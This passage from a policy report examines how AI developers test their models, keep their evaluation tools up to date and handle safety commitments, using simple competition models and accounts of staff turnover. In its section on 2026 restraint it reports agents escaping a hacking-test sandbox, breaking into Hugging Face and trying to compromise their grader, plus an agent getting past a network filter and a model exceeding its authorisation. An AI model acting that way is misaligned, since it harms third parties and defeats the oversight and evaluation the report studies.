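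If Google's account is right, it kept its promise to test, but for several weeks the public couldn't see that it had. Its record on the promise to report is harder to defend, because the White House commitments required a report for every significant public release of a covered model, with no exception for experimental ones. The commitments set no deadline, so Google could argue that a late report still counted. But a report published after millions of people have started using a model comes too late to help anyone decide whether it should be released.

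The same article also contains better news for the voluntary approach. Hersey reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI continued to share their models with government testing bodies in the United States and Britain, though no regulation required it.

### What eight developers disclosed in late 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has published a newer, more detailed comparison of how developers test their models. Its *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security* checks eight developers' public statements against two of the EU code's requirements, on elicitation and outside evaluation. It covers one recent model from each company, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

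Three of the eight companies described how they tried to get the best performance from their models during evaluation. Anthropic reported giving its model tools, revising prompts after studying failures, and testing versions of the model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI reported similar methods but didn't always specify which ones it used in which evaluation. Google DeepMind reported giving its model 10 to 50 attempts at hacking tasks. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are marked "Not Mentioned".

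The number of attempts alone can change a result completely. If a model has a chance *q* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving the task at least once in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt succeeds at least once 46% of the time with 12 attempts (the number OpenAI allowed on some hacking challenges) and 92% of the time with 50. A real attacker can usually try again. A developer that reports a low hacking score without saying how many attempts it allowed tells its readers very little, even if it kept its promise to publish the result.

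The record on outside evaluation is a little better. OpenAI named nine organisations that had tested GPT-5 or its safeguards, including METR, Apollo Research and government bodies in the United States and Britain. It gave outside testers up to three weeks of continuous access before release. According to the Future of Life Institute, these tests finished only after OpenAI had deployed the model widely inside the company. This did not break the White House commitments, because the promises on testing concerned public releases, but a model can also do damage on a company's own network.

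Anthropic named two outside testers, UK AISI and Apollo Research, which both looked for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Google DeepMind said it had given outside testers more than three weeks to test for hacking, weapons and other dangers, but it didn't name them. xAI and Z.ai also claimed to have used outside evaluators, but only in their answers to the institute's survey. xAI didn't name its testers, so outsiders can't ask them what they found or whether their tools worked. Z.ai named one partner, a research academy under the Chinese industry ministry.

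The Future of Life Institute again recorded no outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments, so they had made no promise of that kind. Meta signed both. It was among the five companies that met the White House indicator on safety evaluations because it had published tests of Llama 3.3 for hacking and weapons risks. Its silence about outside testing of Llama 4 looks more like a lapse, although it may have used outside testers without announcing it.

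This makes non-signatories an important gap in any count of kept promises, since a company that promises nothing has a perfect record.

### The tools OpenAI has retired

Developers' commitments so far mostly concern tests and reports. Developers have promised much less often to maintain their evaluation tools, and OpenAI's decisions about two such tools can look more alarming than they are.

OpenAI published *simple-evals*, a small collection of tests, so that others could see how it had arrived at the accuracy figures for its latest models. In July 2025 it posted a notice there saying that it would no longer update the collection for new models or benchmark results. The last models in the collection's table are from April 2025, so it has no results for GPT-5 or later models.

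OpenAI did this openly, and it had already warned in the instructions that it wouldn't actively maintain the collection. The tests mostly measured general knowledge, mathematics and coding. OpenAI had marked two of them as saturated for its newer models, and it kept the code for three others available. OpenAI changed a useful practice, but arguably it had never promised to continue it.

The second tool, the Evals platform, lets outside developers test their own products. OpenAI's example is a program that sorts technical support requests into hardware, software and other problems. On 3 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would wind the service down. By mid-November it had made the service read-only, with the final shutdown scheduled for 30 November.

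Users therefore had 180 days' notice and a suggested replacement, the open-source program Promptfoo. They still have to do some upkeep themselves. OpenAI (2026) explains how to rebuild each test by hand and warns that some scores may not match the old ones exactly. It advises users to validate any grader they recreate, particularly one that uses a language model. METR faced a similar problem on a larger scale when it moved to Inspect.

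The closures show that outside users can't count on a developer to maintain a free or commercial tool indefinitely, even when the developer behaves well and gives plenty of notice. They provide little evidence about the tests that OpenAI runs on its own models for hacking or biological weapons, because those tests could improve or decay whether or not OpenAI maintained the two tools.

#### Access to old models

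Evaluators also depend on developers for access to old models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and three months for specialised versions, unless safety or legal concerns require it to move faster. It gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3, which it plans to remove from its standard service on 11 December 2026.

But OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, only three months later, which appears to fall short of its own rule. It may have a reason for treating these older models differently, and it sometimes lets customers pay for continued access on dedicated machines. Still, an evaluator that wanted to rerun GPT-4o on a repaired set of tasks would have half the time it might have expected.

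#### The Safety Evaluations Hub

In May 2025, OpenAI opened a web page called the Safety Evaluations Hub to show how its models perform on tests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), false statements and conflicting instructions. The page doesn't replace the reports in which OpenAI describes its tests for hacking and weapons risks.

OpenAI said it would update the hub periodically so that people could follow a model's results after launch. Unlike most of the White House promises, this was a commitment to continuing work. But OpenAI set no dates for the updates. If it added nothing for a year, critics could call that a lapse, and the company could answer that the next update was on its way.

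### Anthropic's testing interval

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to evaluate its models for the next level of danger at every fourfold increase in effective compute. This measure combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic also promised to evaluate its models every three months, to catch gains from better prompts, tools and further training.

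The second version, in October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the other interval from three months to six. Anthropic published the change, and it may have improved the tests, since three months is a short time to build tasks, elicit a model's full ability and read the logs. But the longer interval also means a dangerous ability can go unnoticed for longer. At METR's January 2026 rate, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.6 over the extra three months.

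Anthropic also reviewed how well it had followed the first version and disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late, which was a very small breach. It said it had used the extra time to improve the tests and that the delay had posed minimal risk.

In the same review, Anthropic also acknowledged that in some evaluations it might have got slightly better performance from its models with standard techniques, such as having them reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This admission matters more for upkeep, because outsiders can check a date but would have had little chance of discovering this weakness on their own. A company that wanted a clean record could have run the tests on time without these techniques and reported full compliance.

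Revisions are also hard to judge, even when developers make them openly. Anthropic missed a three-month deadline and then adopted a six-month one. A critic could fairly say that it relaxed the rule because it had failed to meet it, and a supporter could just as fairly say that it learned from experience that the rule was too tight. Anthropic's disclosure of the missed date helps, because without it outsiders would have had only the more flattering explanation. Anthropic changed the policy again in February 2026, when it also loosened its pledge to pause development.

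### An alleged breach of SB 53

California's SB 53 gives such promises some legal force by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. An early accusation under the law concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI treated the model as having "High" hacking capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

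OpenAI disputed this. It said its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined High hacking capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without supervision. Based on proxy evaluations and the judgement of its own experts, it concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. It told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

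Part of the dispute is about what the framework's wording required. If it plainly required the safeguards for any model with High hacking capability, OpenAI broke its promise and probably the law. If the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI has a better defence, although it wrote the framework itself. A developer that can interpret an ambiguity in its own favour after building a model has almost as much freedom as one that can revise its framework without telling anyone.

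The other part depends on evaluation tools. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it used substitutes while it worked on better ones. If those substitutes understate what the model can do, OpenAI's reading of the framework would exempt a model that should have had the safeguards. SB 53 doesn't set a minimum quality for such tests. The Attorney General could therefore win or lose a case over the meaning of one passage in the framework without anyone establishing whether the substitutes worked.

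## What competition does to upkeep

OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. If it had delayed the release to build one, a rival could have released a better coding model in the meantime. Such competition can lead a developer to put off upkeep even when its managers think the work is worthwhile. A simple game with invented numbers shows why.

### A game with two developers

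Two developers each start with 10. Without knowing what the other will do, each decides whether to maintain its evaluation tools. Upkeep costs 2. A developer that skips upkeep while its rival does it gets to market sooner and takes 3 from the rival. Each developer that skips upkeep also adds 2 to each developer's expected loss, because an accident with one company's model would hurt the other's business too.

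The table gives A's result first, then B's.

| | B maintains | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A maintains | 8 and 8 | 3 and 11 |
| A skips | 11 and 3 | 6 and 6 |

If B maintains its tools, A gets 11 by skipping and 8 by maintaining. If B skips, A gets 6 by skipping and 3 by maintaining. Skipping leaves A better off by 3 either way, and the same is true for B, so both skip. Each gets 6, but would have gotten 8 if both had maintained their tools.

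Let *c* be the cost of upkeep, *k* the business that a lone skipper takes, and *d* the loss that each skipper adds to both companies. A developer's gain from skipping is

$$c + k - d = 2 + 3 - 2 = 3$$

Both developers would do better if both maintained their tools, as long as 2*d* is greater than *c*. So with these values of *c* and *k*, when *d* is between 1 and 5, neither developer maintains its tools, even though both would be better off if both did.

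### Fines, shared tools and customers

If a regulator catches neglect with probability *q* and fines the developer *F*, the expected gain from skipping maintenance falls by *qF*. Developers then maintain their tools only if *qF* exceeds 3. When the regulator catches a quarter of the neglect (*q* = 0.25), the fine has to exceed 12. With each unit worth $1 million, that is twelve times the maximum fine for one violation under California's SB 53. A regulator that caught three-quarters of the neglect would need a fine just over 4, but neglect is hard to detect because a worn-out test still produces a score.

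A shared tool that cut the cost of upkeep from 2 to 0.5 would lower the gain from skipping it to 1.5, so at the same rate of detection a fine above 6 would be enough to deter skipping. Even a free tool would leave a gain of 1, because a developer could still take business by launching sooner. In this game, a legal duty is therefore still needed, though shared tools such as Inspect make it easier to enforce.

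Developers might also respond to better safety tools by moving faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that divide their computing power between customers, safety work and research on stronger models. At the start they put 5% into safety and 50% into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes that chance from another group's scenario and doesn't treat it as an estimate. If every company has to put 25% into safety, they raise research to 75% of their computing power, the most they can, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. With the same safety effort and a common limit on research, it would be about 4%. Evaluation tools are only part of safety work, so these numbers don't apply to their upkeep, but developers might react to upkeep in the same way.

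Customers could make fines unnecessary. If they paid a developer over 3 extra for a well-tested model, skipping upkeep would no longer be profitable. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar argument in response to calls for a slowdown. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he said that developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. But customers can rarely tell whether a test has worn out, and if they recognised good testing only half the time, the extra payment would have to be above 6.

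### The assumptions behind the result

The most important assumption is that skipping upkeep wins business. If *k* were zero, a developer would gain nothing by skipping upkeep, since it would save 2 and expect to lose 2.

An earlier model helps to judge whether 3 is a reasonable value. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), an unsafe developer works *s* times as fast as a safe one, and the two share a market worth *b* in proportion to their speed. Against a safe rival, the unsafe developer therefore takes

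$$k = \frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{s-1}{s+1}$$

Two developers working at the same speed each get 10 from a market worth 20, as in the game above. To take 3 from its rival, a developer would have to be about 1.86 times as fast. Skipping upkeep probably doesn't save that much time. If it made a developer 10% faster, *k* would be about 0.5, and a fine of 2 would be enough at *q* = 0.25. The pressure to skip upkeep would be greater in a market where a slight lead wins most of the customers.

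The timing of the work also matters. Rechecking tasks between launches need not delay a product, but replacing a saturated test a week before launch may. Competition therefore probably discourages repairs just before a launch more than routine ones.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes another well-known model, from 2016, in which Armstrong and colleagues had competitors choose how safe to be, with the highest scorer winning the race. Each could improve its chances by cutting safety, which encouraged the others to do the same. The result depends partly on "enmity", or how much a company minds a rival winning. A company with no enmity values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, while one with full enmity values that victory no more than a disaster.

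*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) adds that such a race could continue until winning was barely worthwhile.

If *d*, the expected loss from skipping maintenance, rose above 5, each developer would maintain its tools out of self-interest, whatever its rival did. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) get a comparable result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, using a more elaborate model in which two companies choose how fast to advance and a disaster would end both companies' profits. The companies race when the risk is low, but only restraint is stable at high risk. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Neither model includes harm to the public.

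The game also assumes that developers choose only once. If they play repeatedly, A can threaten to stop maintaining its tools for good once B stops. Let δ be how much a developer values the next round compared with the present one. It keeps up the work if

$$\frac{8}{1-\delta} \ge 11 + \frac{6\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which holds when δ is at least 0.6. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, δ has to be at least 0.77. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new abilities for a while. Neglected upkeep is probably harder to notice than a new model, so rivals would have trouble policing each other.

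*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a laboratory version of the race responded to their opponents' earlier choices, and that those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Participants in an experiment have much less at stake than companies do, but the finding suggests that developers in second or third place need the closest watching.

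### Where developers have given way

Shortened testing is the most direct evidence for the model. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside testers days to run evaluations, when it used to give them months. OpenAI answered that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

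Both reports concern models that OpenAI has long since replaced, and they are about running tests rather than repairing them. But frequent testing can leave less time for repairs. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in 2024 partly because the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. That pressure came from Anthropic's own rule rather than from competition, and a law that required frequent tests could have the same effect.

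#### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and assess whether the adjustment meaningfully increased the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

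The clause shows that OpenAI expected competitive pressure, but not that it gave in to any. The clause also covers safeguards rather than tests, and OpenAI would need good tests to meet the conditions it set, because it would have to work out how much danger a weaker safeguard added. A developer that had neglected its tools could more easily conclude that the added danger was small.

#### Anthropic's third policy

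Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped a pledge, implied in earlier versions, to pause development if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. The company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

The new policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

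- If it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This lasts only as long as the lead.
- If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will delay until it matches them.
- If one competitor finds a clearly better way of reducing risk at a similar cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

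These commitments suit the game fairly well, because each applies when a developer gives up little by holding back or when others hold back too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has the appendix on competitors.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one careful developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Gan's model only partly supports this. If one of the three companies cuts its research almost to nothing, the others slow down too, from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Acting alone therefore helps, but it brings only 27% of the improvement that a common limit would. However, the companies in the model are equally careful, whereas Anthropic's argument is about careless rivals taking the lead.

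The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it always had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the pledge extended the clause to any rival about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

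Dropping the pledge may even have made honest testing easier. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could mean very expensive protections or a pause. A more accurate test could therefore hurt the business. Accurate results could now disrupt fewer of Anthropic's plans, but they also do less to stop a dangerous model.

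Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its published safety goals, whatever its competitors did. They expect such promises to be relatively cheap. A similar promise for evaluation tools would be useful because rivals gain far less when a company pays a few more engineers than when it stops training models.

### The restraint of 2026

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that shortly before Anthropic changed its policy, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators. However, OpenAI slowed down within six months of the change.

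Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and work on its next model, Astra, and slowed other development. Axios reported that the training pause covered work aimed at deployment and lasted two weeks. Anthropic said in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

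OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got past a network filter during training. Later that month, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

The simple game doesn't predict any of this. A two-week pause may do a developer very little harm, but shelving a flagship model gives rivals a real chance to gain ground. OpenAI also acted on an unwelcome result from its own tests, which is good evidence against the idea that developers don't want accurate tests.

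Incidents are the most likely explanation for the restraint. The first pauses followed the Hugging Face attack, and came before OpenAI called for mandatory national rules or Amodei published his September essay asking the industry to slow down. In the game, an incident raises *d*, the loss a company expects from being careless. Other motives are harder to rule out by late September, because developers were facing possible regulation and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that companies sometimes act out of caution before a share sale. If incidents are the main cause, the restraint may fade as people forget them.

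It is less clear that any of this protected spending on evaluation tools. The Hugging Face attack began inside a safety evaluation. According to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped from the isolated environment in which OpenAI was running a set of hacking tests called ExploitGym, and they tried to compromise the system grading them. OpenAI therefore had an urgent reason to repair its isolation and scoring, but not to replace saturated tasks, which don't lead to attacks on other companies.

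Pausing can also mean less testing. In September OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, and Anthropic's pause in August also stopped evaluations. Pausing was sensible if the test environments were unsafe, and it may have given engineers time to repair them. Neither company has published what it spent on repairs.

### Competing to let evaluators in

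Competition can also make developers more open. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators a place inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. METR will publish its own assessments, which Anthropic can't block. Anthropic can ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, carries out narrower reviews than METR and needs Anthropic's permission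 to publish the results.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Altman had matched Anthropic's promise in less than a day, but in Mowshowitz's view OpenAI had still not matched Anthropic's practice two months later.

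Evaluators with this kind of access can see when a developer last rechecked its tasks, so they notice neglect sooner. But a developer can give METR access without hiring anyone to fix the problems METR finds. The published accounts of these arrangements describe access and publication rights but don't mention a budget for repairs.

### How far competitors may cooperate

Developers could reduce the competitive pressure by agreeing to maintain their tools together, but competition law limits what they can agree on. In the United States, the Sherman Act restricts agreements between competitors that reduce output or slow innovation. Holland & Knight warns that an agreement to slow down AI development could fall under it, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. A lawsuit already alleges that leading developers coordinated to slow progress, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust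 & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver because the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

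Sharing repairs to tests is probably much safer legally than agreeing on a pace of development. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement in which US authorities said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A list of faulty hacking tasks is more like that information than like a price or a release date.

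Joint decisions about pass marks are riskier. In *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model reaches the market. In December 2024, the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the US guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which might have settled such questions.

Companies can also be fined for agreeing to do too little. According to Clubic, carmakers worked together on cleaner exhaust technology, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion for then agreeing not to do better than the law required. AI developers that shared a hacking test could face a similar complaint if they also agreed not to use a harder one.

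## What staff turnover does to upkeep

A developer that withstands competitive pressure and pays for upkeep can still lose the ability to maintain its tests when a few people leave, because much of what a test's builders know about it never gets into the code.

Departing staff may know, for example, that one hacking task copies a method from a real attack. A successor who sees only that it resembles three other tasks may delete it. Departing staff may also know that another task fails whenever a server responds slowly, so they ignore failures there. A successor may take the same failure as a sign that the model can't do the task, and report a score that is too low.

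Thresholds are especially easy to misread. Suppose a team wants extra safeguards once a model can solve 70% of a set of hacking tasks. The team knows that the scorer rejects correct answers on 30% of them and has no time to fix it, so it sets the threshold at 49% (0.7 × 0.7). Two years later a successor repairs the scorer but leaves the threshold alone. A model that can solve 60% of the tasks would have scored 42% before the repair and now scores 60%, so the developer adds safeguards that the original team thought unnecessary. It would be more dangerous if the successor found an old note that mentions 70% and raised the threshold without repairing the scorer, because a model would then have to solve every task to trigger the safeguards.

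### The chance of losing everyone

Suppose *n* people understand a test, each has a chance *q* of leaving in any year, they leave independently, and nobody replaces them. The chance that all of them have gone within *t* years is

$$\left(1-(1-q)^t\right)^n$$

Someone with a 25% chance of leaving each year has a 44% chance of leaving within two years. If two such people understand the test, the chance that both leave in that time is about 19%. With a third person, the chance that all of them leave falls to 8%.

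Replacing whoever leaves also helps. If the remaining expert needs six months on average to train the newcomer, the chance of losing all the knowledge within two years falls from 19% to about 9%.

These figures are too optimistic if the company might dissolve the whole team, because then everyone stops working on the test at once and nobody stays to train a successor. Let *D* be the chance that this happens within the period, and *r* the chance that any one person leaves for other reasons. The chance of losing everyone becomes

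$$D + (1-D)r^n$$

Suppose the company has a 10% chance of dissolving the team each year, and resignations are rarer, so each person's total yearly risk of leaving is still 25%. Over two years, *D* is 0.19 and *r* is about 0.31. The chance of losing everyone rises from 19% to 27% with two people, and from 1.6% to 19% with five. Hiring more experts therefore protects a test well against resignations but hardly at all against a reorganisation.

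All of these rates are invented. The formula also assumes that everyone on a dissolved team has left the company, when many of them may still work there. A successor can ask them questions for as long as they stay and remember the answers.

### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety work. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* lists three teams the company dissolved: Superalignment and AGI Readiness, both in 2024, and Mission Alignment early in 2026. Jan Leike, a co-founder of Superalignment, resigned in 2024 and complained publicly that safety culture had come second to shiny products. These teams worked mostly on long-term research and advice, so closing them probably did little direct damage to the tests OpenAI runs before a release.

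The Preparedness team matters more for upkeep, because its job was to work out whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI closed it at the end of July 2026. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Neither side disputes the new arrangement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, such as biological risks and hacking, and nobody appears to have lost a job. According to OpenAI, the research leaders for these subjects all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

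The people who maintained the biology tests may therefore still maintain them from another team. Constantin worries instead that no single team has a full overview any more. OpenAI's framework uses the same threshold labels, such as "High", for different dangers. Without that overview, separate groups could gradually come to mean different things by the same label, although a shared boss might prevent it.

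The changes in leadership are clearer. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), citing Wired, reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff in July that he was leaving. He joined OpenAI in 2021 and took over the role in 2024, when his predecessor, Lilian Weng, left to co-found another company. Jain replaced him, at first as interim head, so three people have held the post in about two years. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) adds that the company's ethics chief and chief futurist have also left, and that some employees see the repeated reshuffling as a sign of instability.

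People have moved in the other direction as well. Dylan Scandinaro, who led the Preparedness team, came to OpenAI from Anthropic in February 2026. According to Adnkronos, he is staying at OpenAI but will now focus on AI systems that can improve themselves. He led Preparedness for only about six months, as long as the handover in the example above. At Anthropic, the researchers METR placed inside the company in October have increased the number of people who can learn how its tests work.

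OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote to staff that the company was making the July changes because release cycles had "come down greatly" and it had bigger problems coordinating its safety work than ever before. Shorter cycles also leave less time for handovers, so a new maintainer may have to run a test on the next model before understanding how the test can fail.

Chen wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. This could improve upkeep, because evaluators who learn early about a model's new abilities can start replacing a saturated test sooner. But the safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, who is also responsible for research, so an evaluator may find it harder to insist on a repair that delays a launch.

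OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times covers who leads the work, and outsiders can't infer from that whether any test, such as one for hacking, got worse. In September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of a bad result in its internal tests, so its testing had clearly not collapsed. But that result concerned whether the model kept to what it was authorised to do, so it is weak evidence about tests for biological weapons, where neglect might not show for a long time.

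### Turnover in government

Public bodies have had the same trouble, and some important posts in Brussels stayed empty for a long time. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs who drafted the EU's code called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 to implement the AI Act as a whole.

Counts of the safety unit's current staff differ a little. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the number at 36 in late July, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing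 Politico, put it at 37.

A few days after Stan's article, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all of them are new and join the safety unit, it will have about 75 people, three-quarters of the 100 the chairs asked for. But the unit already has about 38 people, so AP may have counted existing staff. Even 100 might not be enough for long. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report recommending at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

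The unit also went about 18 months without a permanent head. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in December 2025 that Matthieu Delescluse would fill the post, which had been vacant since the office opened in June 2024. The office still had no lead scientific adviser then, and a recent departure made more leadership changes likely. Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of EU telecoms policy, but tportal notes that he hasn't worked directly on AI safety. He will probably have to rely heavily on his technical staff to tell him when a developer's test no longer works, which makes their departures more damaging.

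Such people are hard to keep at the salaries on offer. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found recent job advertisements offering between $55,000 and $120,000, taxed at very low rates, while technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn seven figures. The chairs recommended copying UK AISI, which sent recruiters to California, paid technical staff well above normal government rates and hired quickly. That works for one agency at a time, but the agencies also recruit from each other. Friederike Grosse-Holz, one of the EU unit's early recruits, came from UK AISI.

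#### The US center

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's evaluator of advanced models, lost two directors within about three months in 2026. Collin Burns held the job for only days in April. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials removed Burns after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July, and the head of CAISI's parent institute became acting director.

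Burns's removal also matters for who can do this work. Many people who understand dangerous-capability tests learned about them at a developer. A government that disqualifies people for this experience has fewer candidates to choose from, though it is legitimate to worry that officials might favour a former employer.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has had other departures and still had no permanent leader in November. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Turnover could explain this, because publishing requires staff who can defend the results, but so could political pressure or a budget of only $10 million a year. Former officials told the reporter that the administration had recently asked staff to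 report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could lead the center to alter or mute its findings. The center may also still be testing models and keeping the results private.

Representative Jay Obernolte wants Congress to make the center a permanent part of its parent institute. A statute could protect the center from a president who wanted to close it, but its directors and engineers could still leave.

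#### UK AISI

Turnover at UK AISI could affect more evaluators than turnover at most public bodies, because so many evaluators use Inspect. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the ministry that housed the institute and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. Hogarth is well placed to judge that risk, but his warning doesn't show how many staff have resigned.

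The institute has several senior people who could provide continuity. Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced Leung's appointment in September, and two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the institute's letter to Burnham in November. The engineers probably matter more to users of Inspect. Others could copy the code if the team broke up, but someone new to it would need much longer to answer questions like those Apollo Research put to the maintainers.

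### What the remedies preserve

Good notes are the easiest protection against what is lost when staff leave. The builders can record why they chose each task, which failures on it they have learned to ignore, and what level of ability each threshold stands for. One sentence explaining the 49% threshold would have prevented both mistakes in the earlier example.

When people document their work, they tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them. Even the published papers behind Inspect Evals fairly often omitted settings that its maintainers needed. Researchers wrote those papers for strangers, so a busy team's notes to itself are unlikely to be more complete.

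Full logs preserve details that nobody thought to write down. A newcomer can use them to see whether a model failed or a tool crashed, and to repeat the run with the same settings. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows that people can work out a lot about tasks they didn't write, but the audit took at least 828 reviews by engineers. Repeating an old run also requires access to the old model, which METR didn't always have. Newcomers also can't learn from logs why the evaluation's builders thought a score of 70% was dangerous.

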